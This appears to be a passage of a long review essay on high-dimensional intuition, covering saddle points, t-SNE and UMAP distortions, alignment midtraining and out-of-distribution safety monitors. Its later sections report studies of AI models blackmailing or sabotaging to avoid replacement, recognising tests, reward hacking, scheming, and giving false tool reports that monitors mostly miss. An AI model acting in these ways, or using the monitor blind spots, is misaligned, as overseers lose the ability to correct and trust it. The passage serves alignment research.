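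Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, blamed this explanation on intuition from low dimensions. Their argument concerns critical points, where the slope is zero in every direction. Near a critical point, the loss is approximately

L = L₀ + ½(λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + …),

where L₀ is the loss at the point itself, vᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th principal direction and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. If every λᵢ is positive, all directions lead up and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and there is still a way down.

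Suppose each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest. A quarter of all critical points would then be local minima with two parameters, but only about one in 10³⁰¹ would be with 1,000 parameters.

This rough argument implies that there are almost no minima, so the loss at the critical point must matter too. Dauphin and colleagues drew on a result by the physicists Bray and Dean about random Gaussian functions. The curvatures at a critical point of such a function follow a semicircular distribution, whose centre moves towards negative values as the loss rises. When the centre is at zero, half the directions lead down. When the centre is above zero by half the semicircle's radius, about 20% still lead down, or about 200 directions for a function of 1,000 variables. The curvatures are all positive only near the lowest possible loss. Local minima therefore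 exist, but nearly all of them have a loss close to the lowest possible.

Saddles can still slow training. The surface around them is often nearly flat, so gradient descent takes tiny steps and seems to have reached a minimum. Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, does worse. On the surface 5x² − y², it jumps from any starting point to the saddle at (0, 0), because dividing by a negative curvature reverses the downhill step. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead, which moves the search away from the saddle.

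### What the experiments found

To test the theory, Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, both reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, and used Newton's method to look for critical points. For the digits they ran 200 searches, half starting near points that training had passed through and half from random parameters. Critical points with a higher loss had a larger share of downhill directions, as the theory predicted. But the distribution of curvatures wasn't a semicircle, and many curvatures were close to zero.

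They also trained a network with seven hidden layers to compress and reconstruct digits. Gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When they continued from there with their own method, the error fell to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. This suggests that gradient descent had stalled on a plateau, where the error could still be reduced, rather than in a poor local minimum.

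The survey of critical points is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) showed that searches of this kind can stop where the slope is only lower than it is nearby. In one of their examples, a function of two variables has its only critical point at x = −3, but some searches settle near x = 1.4, where the slope is still about 3.3. When they searched a real network's loss, such regions produced a relationship between loss and downhill directions that closely resembled the one from 2014. The earlier survey may therefore have measured places that weren't critical points.

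Poor local minima also exist. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) presents constructed datasets that produce very bad ones. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) exactly describes the local minima of two-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs to imitate another two-layer network. Training can end in the poor ones, but it reaches the global minima more easily when the network has more hidden units than it needs. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't explain why large networks train well, because spare parameters also matter.

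The question was still unsettled in November 2026. Huang and Deng (2026) note in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that nobody has verified the assumptions behind the comparison with random landscapes for the networks people use in practice. Researchers have proved that deep networks without non-linear units have no poor local minima, but only for squared error. Even then, networks with more than three layers can have saddles where no direction curves downwards, so a search has to rely on subtler changes in the loss to escape.

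*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that a loss landscape can have no bad valleys and still be very hard to descend. It studies a class of models in which every local minimum with the smallest possible parameters is a global one. At some of their saddles, moving a small distance t along the downhill path reduces the loss only in proportion to t^N, where N grows with how much the model has to learn in one step. If N is 10, moving 0.1 units reduces the loss by roughly one part in ten billion.

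The valleys are partly an effect of drawing too few dimensions. Along a straight line between the parameters of two trained networks, the loss usually rises and then falls, so a graph of it shows a ridge between two valleys. But Huang and Deng describe experiments that found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stays low. For some types of network with enough spare parameters, all the global minima provably form one connected region.

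### Slices through a real loss surface

Some pictures of loss surfaces are made from measurements. Researchers choose two directions through a trained network's parameters and plot the loss at each point of that plane. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, proved that if the directions are random, the expected curvature in the plot is proportional to the average curvature over all directions. A saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, therefore rarely looks like a saddle in a plot with random directions.

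For example, a critical point might have 1,000 independent directions, of which 550 curve up and 450 curve down equally strongly. The average curvature is slightly positive, and a random direction mixes all 1,000, so it almost always curves up. About 94% of random two-dimensional slices would show a bowl, even though 450 independent directions curve down. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend slicing along the directions with the strongest upward and downward curvature instead.

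Random slices also fail to show the path a network took during training, because random directions are almost perpendicular to it. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. This makes the path visible, but *PCA of high dimensional random walks* found that a random walk on a flat landscape gives a similar-looking picture, so the curve in such a plot may reveal little about the landscape.

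### What a flat page has to lose

Plots of real data face the same problem as slices of a loss surface. Suppose two clusters are standard Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions with centres 10 standard deviations apart. They share less than a millionth of their probability. If we project them onto a random plane, the gap typically shrinks to

10 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.45,

but each cluster still has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. On the page, the clusters share 82% of their probability and look like one blob. A plane that contained the line between the centres would show the full gap, so the choice of plane matters enormously.

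Some methods place each point separately instead of projecting them all onto one plane, but they can't preserve every distance either. Points from a high-dimensional Gaussian are all nearly the same distance apart, but at most three points on a page can be equidistant. Among 10,000 points on a page, the largest distance is at least about 100 times the smallest.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough. For any n points, however many coordinates they have, some projection to about

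8 ln n / ε²

dimensions changes every distance between them by no more than a fraction ε. For 10,000 points, that is 1,842 dimensions for an error of 20% and about 7,400 for an error of 10%. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, describe the 1,842 dimensions as a requirement, but the formula is a guarantee for the worst case. Points that lie on a flat sheet need only two. Still, data that vary in hundreds of directions will generally lose a great deal on a page.

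The two most popular plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are therefore designed to keep neighbours together rather than preserve most distances. For each pair of points, t-SNE calculates a probability p that is high if they are close in the full data, and a probability q that is high if they are close on the page. It then moves the points on the page to minimise the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Neighbours that end up far apart add a lot to this divergence, because p is large and q is small, while distant points that end up close together add very little. The resulting plot usually shows separate clusters, and the distances between them mean little.

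### The elephant

In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. Chari and Pachter describe how biologists use t-SNE and UMAP plots of these data to judge whether groups of cells are distinct types, whether a correction has successfully merged data from two experiments, and how cells change as they develop. They argue that the plots are unreliable for all three purposes.

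Researchers compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the two-dimensional picture with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Even at 0.7, only about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same.

Such distortions can change a scientific conclusion. In one of Chari and Pachter's tests, two methods of merging data from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well, but the UMAP plots showed good mixing for one method and poor mixing for the other. A biologist would have had no sound reason to choose between them based on the plots. Chari and Pachter also cite a case in which researchers published an incorrect account of how cells develop, based on apparent connections between cell types in a plot.

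In their best-known demonstration, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances as well as it could. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP plots did, or better. They concluded that the shapes in ordinary plots are arbitrary and advised biologists against using such plots to explore data.

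Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They used the same three datasets to test whether the plots keep similar cells together:

| | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types identified correctly from neighbours on the page | over 90% | under 62% |
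| Ten nearest neighbours that are the same as in the full data | 15–40% | under 5% |

The plots from t-SNE and UMAP also separated the cell types much more clearly, which refutes the claim that they are no more faithful to the data than a plot shaped like an elephant. But the second row matches Chari and Pachter's own measurement of neighbours. Most of a cell's neighbours on the page are not its nearest neighbours in the data, although they are usually cells of the same type. A biologist can therefore learn from the plot which type a cell probably belongs to, but not which cells it most resembles.

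The result in the first row may be circular, because the original researchers had defined the cell types by clustering the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated data with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This shows that the methods can find real groups, but not how often they produce islands where no groups exist.

### Islands that aren't there

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) applied UMAP to a three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters. The plot still showed denser and sparser patches. These hardly changed over 1,000 runs, so an analyst who repeated the plot to check it would have gained false confidence. Adding a little noise to the data before each run helped expose such patterns.

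The same paper discusses a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project's researchers published a UMAP plot, coloured by participants' self-reported race, in which the clusters appeared sharply separate. Critics objected that the figure falsely implied that race is biologically determined. *Visualizing Uncertainty* attributes the apparent separation to UMAP.

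The choice of plot can make this worse. *Stop Lying to Me* (Gamage, Cook and colleagues, 2025) shows eight plots of one dataset made with different methods and settings. Some have between three and six separate clusters, one has stringy branches, and two have clusters that barely separate. Gamage and colleagues say that analysts tend to pick plots with large gaps, and that the gaps almost always disappear when they view the data from many angles. This is their experience, not a controlled study, but analysts could plausibly choose a misleading picture over a duller, more accurate one in this way.

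*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined the use of such plots in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that people often use them to confirm findings as well as to generate ideas. If an analyst keeps adjusting a plot until it shows the expected groups, the plot provides little independent support for those groups.

### How to read such a plot

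Both sides of the elephant dispute agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances and that nobody should use them as input for further calculations. They disagree about using the plots to explore data. Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses, provided that researchers then check those hypotheses against the full data.

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, take a similar view. Their 21 authors include Kobak and Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, so the guidance comes partly from people with a stake in these methods. They tell readers not to interpret the distances between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots. They also advise researchers to try several methods and settings, to report how many neighbours the plot preserves, and to remove the tick marks from the axes, because tick marks suggest that distances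 on the page are measurable.

Defenders of the plots cite discoveries that began with one, such as clusters of retracted papers in a large collection of abstracts. A false cluster does little harm if someone checks it against the data before relying on it. This is harder to do with a sketch of distribution shift, because a sketch has no underlying dataset to check it against.

### Has anyone tested the readers?

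This evidence shows that the pictures can be wrong, but not how they affect people's judgement. User studies have been relatively rare, according to de Bodt and colleagues. The closest to a direct test is probably *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used 12 methods to plot eight datasets and showed the plots to 60 people, mostly graduate students. The participants had to find clusters, say which cluster a point belonged to, pick the cluster nearest to a given one, and pick the densest cluster. The researchers scored the answers against the class labels or the distances and densities in the full data.

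People found clusters best with UMAP. 89% of the points they selected were correct, and they found 89% of the points they should have. Methods that only project the data onto a plane were better for comparing densities, and no method was best at all four tasks. But the researchers chose datasets with clusters that at least one method could separate, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people see clusters that don't exist.

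Other studies suggest that people are unsure how far to trust two-dimensional plots. *t-viSNE* (2020) asked two groups using different software how well a t-SNE plot preserved the original distances. The group without the paper's own tool for inspecting plots gave scattered answers, which tended towards "only slightly" and "I do not know". *DumbleDR* (2021) describes an earlier study by Lewis and van der Maaten, in which people picked good and bad plots from a selection. People with more expertise agreed with one another more, though agreement doesn't show that they were right.

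There seems to be no published experiment that gives two groups the same facts, shows only one of them a two-dimensional drawing, and compares their predictions about high-dimensional data. One may exist, since the relevant research is spread across several fields. Without such an experiment, we don't know how many readers of Herd's map expect a random step from the bay to reach the beach, or whether picturing the problem in two dimensions led Sahoo and colleagues to mistake a 31° turn for a 1° turn.

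## Can wider training data or a monitor deal with unfamiliar inputs?

Herd's map of land and water suggests two ways to deal with unfamiliar inputs. Developers can extend the land by training on a wider range of situations, or add a monitor that flags any input in the water. In a high-dimensional space, whether either works depends more on what a model learns from the training data than on how much of the space the data cover.

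### How much of the space must training cover?

Herd proposes training on more kinds of decision and in more varied contexts. He cites earlier robotics work in which widely varying the walls, lighting and furniture in a simulator helped a flying robot cope with real rooms. Most training would still concern everyday uses, and he thinks adding a small share of broader examples might cost little.

The arithmetic behind the doubt raised under his post is correct. Covering slightly more of a high-dimensional space does thin the data by orders of magnitude. Suppose the training situations fill a range in each of d independent directions, and developers widen every range by 10%. The volume grows by a factor of 1.1^d, so the same number of examples is spread more thinly by that factor. It is 1.21 for two directions, about 45 for 40 directions and about 10⁴¹ for 1,000.

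But thinner data don't necessarily make a model's answers worse. Suppose 40 yes-or-no features describe every situation, such as whether the user is a child, whether the model can spend money and whether anyone will check its work. These features have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹², so a million training examples would leave out at least 99.9999% of them. A model that had to memorise the right answer for each combination would need an example of every one.

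Now suppose the right amount of caution is a sum,

caution = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀,

where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it isn't. This rule has only 41 unknown numbers, so 41 examples can be enough to find them: one situation with none of the features, and 40 with one feature each. A model that learns the rule is then right about all 10¹² combinations. That includes the situation with all 40 features, which differs from every training example in at least 39 of them.

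Real examples contain errors, which makes variety more valuable. Suppose developers collect 4,100 examples, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If they use 100 copies of each of the 41 situations above, the prediction for the situation with all 40 features will typically be off by about 4. If they instead vary all the features independently, so that each is present half the time, the typical error is about 0.1 for every combination.

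A sum is an unusually simple rule. If each pair of features also has a joint effect, there are 821 unknowns, and if every combination is a special case, there are again 10¹². So the number of examples a model needs depends on the structure of the correct rule, and on whether the model learns that rule or another that fits the same examples.

Even with a simple rule, more data can't separate two features that always occur together, such as honesty in general and honesty when someone can tell (Herd's example). Only examples in which one feature occurs without the other can separate them, and a few may be enough.

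### Two lessons from the same examples

Developers use alignment midtraining to try to settle such ambiguities in advance. After general pretraining, they train the model on documents about how it should behave, and only then on examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same taste in cheese in different ways. One set attributed it to a preference for affordable things and the other to pro-American values. Both copies then learned from identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the copy given the affordability explanation favoured affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other expressed more pro-American political opinions. A map of the cheese conversations would look the same for both models.

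The method also worked on more serious behaviour. Li and colleagues tested models in fictional workplaces where an AI agent learns that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents and then on simple, single-turn conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, far more than either stage did alone.

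*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how robust such effects are, using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model was trained on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who minimised cost. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

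The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The 40-feature example helps to explain why so few examples mattered, since only those 164 contained any information about which motive was right. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

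Describing a rule was also much less effective than demonstrating it. In another experiment, the documents covered the whole charter but the training examples demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. Models learned those five fully, with or without the documents. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters improved less, reaching 37% compared with 26%. These results come mostly from single training runs on one invented task, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods.

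### How far does good behaviour carry over?

Anthropic's experience suggests that training examples can improve performance on a test without closely resembling it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. The model did one of these things in 22% of tests. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

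A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did equally well with only 3 million tokens. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. On Herd's map, the advice examples would be further from the test than those dilemmas, so distance was a poor predictor of which training data would help.

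But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the advice was also carefully written. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Varying the context alone did help. Adding descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, and more varied instructions, made training on harmful requests slightly but significantly more effective at preventing misconduct in the dilemmas.

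OpenAI reports similarly broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning plus a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other benchmarks, it did better than a model trained with the same amount of computing power. Training on these traits in health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere. One would expect this if the model already represents something like honesty in general, and training in one domain strengthens it in others.

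An earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, had a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the first copy did better on questions resembling the documents. In more realistic conversations the difference mostly disappeared, and when the models acted as agents, neither differed significantly from a copy trained without such documents. The benefit therefore faded as the tests became less like the documents, but the later training included no examples of safe behaviour, which Li and colleagues had found necessary for a large effect.

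*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also cites an experiment in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), models trained to maximise a task reward learned to break rules when that increased the reward, and they did the same on new tasks. The effects of training on safety boundaries also carried over to new tasks, wording and permissions. Whether broad generalisation is desirable therefore depends on the pattern a model has learned.

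Unusual training scenarios may also teach a model to recognise tests. Commenters on Herd's post discussed signs that this had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Herd agreed that it was bad news for his proposal. In the 40-feature example, "this looks like a test" would be a feature of nearly every high-stakes training example. Developers then can't tell from the training data whether the model would behave as well without that feature, and they may find it hard to produce realistic examples that lack it.

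### Why safety may be harder to generalise than skill

Learning to do a task safely may require more examples than learning to do it at all. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, compare the two using the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the right response can change as the task changes. For a function f, it is the largest possible value of

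‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖.

If this constant is L, a training example at distance r from a task determines the right response to that task to within Lr. A learner that relied only on nearby examples would need an example within ε/L of every possible task to keep its error below ε. In d dimensions, that takes roughly (L/ε)^d examples. Doubling L multiplies this number by four in two dimensions, but by about 10¹² in 40.

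Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of control system, requiring robustness to disturbances often raises L. They also trained agents to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. The table gives the agents' imitation errors, which can be compared only within a row.

| | Safe teacher, familiar tasks | Safe teacher, new tasks | Unsafe teacher, familiar tasks | Unsafe teacher, new tasks |
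|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control system | 2.2 | 4,018 | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter avoiding banned areas | 0.6 | 145 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model managing customer records | 16.5 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language model learned to imitate the safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% when it imitated the safe teacher and by 7% when it imitated the unsafe one. It had only about a billion parameters and learned only by imitation, so larger models trained in other ways may do better. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution, which means improving the structure a model learns instead of adding examples.

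### A benchmark with truly unfamiliar failures

If training can't prepare a model for every input, a monitor might catch the resulting failures. Many developers use a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. Testing one on unfamiliar failures is hard because existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets that may already include any failure a researcher can think of.

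Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solved this by training their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the models on seven kinds of failure excluded from this set. They used another language model to check samples of the training data for these failures. It flagged few matches, and they attributed most of those to its mistakes. The underlying models had probably read about such failures in pretraining, so the failures were out of distribution only relative to the safety training.

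The researchers combined a guard model with several measures of unfamiliarity:

- An ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of their scores, in the hope that they would disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
- The perplexity of the conversation under a model trained on safe conversations.
- The Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations and a Gaussian fitted to its activations on safe conversations.
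- A model's own rating of how certain it was that the conversation was acceptable.

They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations, and measured recall, the share of failures it caught. These are the results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
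| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors. These averages include the familiar failures in the first row. Across only the seven unfamiliar kinds, recall rose from 31% to 39%.

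The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members tended to make the same mistakes. The certainty ratings did poorly alone but raised the guard model's average to 41.2%. With Mahalanobis distance, the average was 44.8% using the guard model's activations at the last token, but only 39.4% using the original model's at the same position. Training the guard model to separate safe from unsafe conversations had apparently made its activations more informative about unfamiliar ones too.

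Larger guard models usually did better, but adding detectors sometimes helped more than increasing size. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model without detectors. This didn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest model with both detectors scored 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the largest guard model alone.

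### Does a more varied guard model generalise better?

Feng and colleagues also tested Herd's remedy on the guard models. They trained one model on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh. To check whether variety helped beyond the seventh kind's similarity to any one of the others, they compared this model with six separate models, each trained on one of those six kinds. They counted a failure as caught by the six models if any of them flagged it.

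The single model caught 82% of the scheming and the six separate models caught 58%, and variety helped with scheming at every model size. But the single model caught only 61% of the jailbreaks, compared with 69% for the separate models, and there was little difference for most other failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because six monitors that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%. Even so, variety alone didn't solve the problem, since the single model caught only 2% of the insecure code.

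### Failures that look ordinary

The detectors helped most with failures that are strange in form or style. Many jailbreaks use odd phrasing, and extreme flattery contains many words that are unlikely in a normal answer, which raises the average perplexity. But a false report about a tool can consist entirely of ordinary words. In one MOOD example, the software returns an error when the assistant tries to create a playlist, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. That reply would be normal if the software had worked, and its contradiction of the earlier error hardly affects an average over all the tokens.

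A two-dimensional plot can make such failures look easier to detect than they are. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model this way, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, while insecure code and misuse of tools lay far from it. Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative improvements for failures like these. But the monitor still missed nearly all the insecure code, because recall there rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

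An unfamiliarity score cannot detect some failures. A response that exploits a reward model can be just as likely as an ordinary one, as in the earlier example with pairs of words. A change in a company's safety policy can make an answer wrong without making it less familiar.

Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless. The guard model alone flagged none of the safe conversations translated into Swahili, but with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure reduced that share to 7.6% without lowering average recall.

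So few examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations of the training data. If 20 of N training conversations lie far out in a new direction, they increase the standard deviation in that direction so much that a similar conversation can be at most about √(N/20) standard deviations out. For N = 80,000 that is 63, however far out the conversation was before. But the added examples also make harmful conversations in Swahili look more familiar. The benchmark contains no such conversations, so it doesn't show whether the guard model would catch them.

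False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, and the seven kinds of failure are equally common. In a million conversations, a monitor with both detectors would catch about 39 of the 100 failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If 1% of the conversations were safe ones in Swahili, and the developers hadn't yet added any of these to the training data, the monitor would raise nearly 10,000 more false alarms.

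A more specific check could catch some of the failures that look ordinary. For example, a program could compare what a tool returned with what the assistant told the user. But developers can write such a check only for failures they have already thought of, and an unfamiliarity score is meant to catch the others.

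## When is a low-dimensional picture accurate?

A monitor that reduces a conversation to one score gives a one-dimensional picture of it. On the MOOD benchmark, one such monitor detected most jailbreaks but almost no insecure code. A low-dimensional picture can therefore be adequate for one purpose but not another, depending on which properties of an input affect the outcome and how the inputs change.

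### A picture that loses nothing

A linear classifier gives an input x the score ⟨w, x⟩ and compares it with a cut-off. We can split x into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part adds nothing to the score, so two inputs at the same position along w always get the same answer, however much they differ in other directions.

For example, a one-dimensional picture is accurate for the earlier model with 1,000 coordinates, which goes wrong whenever its score exceeds 5. We can draw its standard Gaussian inputs as a single bell curve along w, with a line at 5. If the average input moves 3 units towards the line, the drawing correctly shows the error rate rising from almost zero to 2.3%. If it moves 30 units perpendicular to w, neither the drawing nor the error rate changes.

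The drawing also accurately shows how far a typical input is from an error. A reader would be wrong only to assume that a random step of that length would reach an error as easily as a directed search does.

### What a picture can leave out

The same reasoning works with more axes and with curved boundaries. If a model's error depends only on the input's projections onto a few directions, its average error depends only on the distribution of inputs along those directions, so a drawing with those directions as its axes is exact for any shift in the inputs.

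A low-dimensional picture is accurate only if the model's error depends on few directions, which is a stronger condition than the right answer depending on few directions. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with two spheres, the right answer depended only on the distance from the centre, but the simplest network's errors could lie along any of 500 axes.

A picture of a real system can at best come close to the exact case. Suppose a drawing's axis a points almost along w, so that w = 0.99a + 0.14b, where b is perpendicular to a. For standard Gaussian inputs, position along a accounts for 98% of the variance in the score. A shift of 20 units in a random direction perpendicular to a typically changes the score by only 0.09. But an optimiser that moves the input 20 units along b changes the score by 2.8 without changing the input's position on the drawing. An accurate picture therefore has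 to fit ordinary inputs well, and the shift or the optimiser has to act mainly along the drawing's axes.

The choice of axes also matters, because the directions that PCA picks may have little effect on the outcome. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) analyses a problem in which a flat diagram is exact, and a variation in which variance is a poor guide to what the diagram should include.

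One case that has been studied is linear regression with many coefficients, where the inputs keep the same distribution but the right answers change. A drawing of the old and new inputs as two blobs would show no shift. Let β be the vector of true coefficients during training and β̃ the vector afterwards. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, then, ignoring noise, a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of ‖β̃‖² on the new answers, and a model that has learned β perfectly has an error of ‖β − β̃‖². So learning β gives a lower error than predicting zero only if β̃ is closer to β than to zero.

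This fits on a page however many coefficients there are, because zero, β and β̃ are three points and three points always lie in a plane. The boundary is the line halfway between zero and β. If κ is the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ is the angle between them, learning helps when

κ cos θ > 1/2.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for well-tuned regression with very many coefficients and examples, more training data always help on one side of this line and always hurt on the other. For instance, if the coefficient vector keeps its length but turns by more than 60°, every extra example makes the predictions worse.

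Two numbers are no longer enough if some features vary more than others. The researchers compared high-variance features with features that had a tenth of the variance but carried just as much of the signal. When the effects of the low-variance features changed strongly, more data first reduced the error and then increased it, because the model needs many examples to learn these features. A plot of the highest-variance directions would leave out the features that caused the increase. People who draw such plots should therefore choose axes by their effect on the outcome.

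### One direction behind many kinds of bad advice

Some behaviour of language models seems to depend on only a few directions. A well-studied example is emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the experiment that revealed it, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes.

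In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models made misaligned by training on harmful datasets share a direction in their activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) describes how they extracted this direction as a difference between average activations and could use it to induce or reduce misalignment. The directions from models trained on different harmful datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8 with each other. In Qwen2.5-14B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

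Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network that produce such directions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the activations in that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

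| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| After harmful training | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| With the top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| With five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads account for most of the behaviour in the financial and sports copies but less than half of it in the medical one. Each rate comes from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

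Nadaf found a small set of directions shared across subjects in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The differences in its activations gave four directions for each of four subjects. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones.

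Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them after training eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Either the trained model also relied on other directions, or this later removal was less effective. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so they may represent a bad adviser in general rather than specifically the spread of bad behaviour to new subjects.

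### Where the shared direction fails

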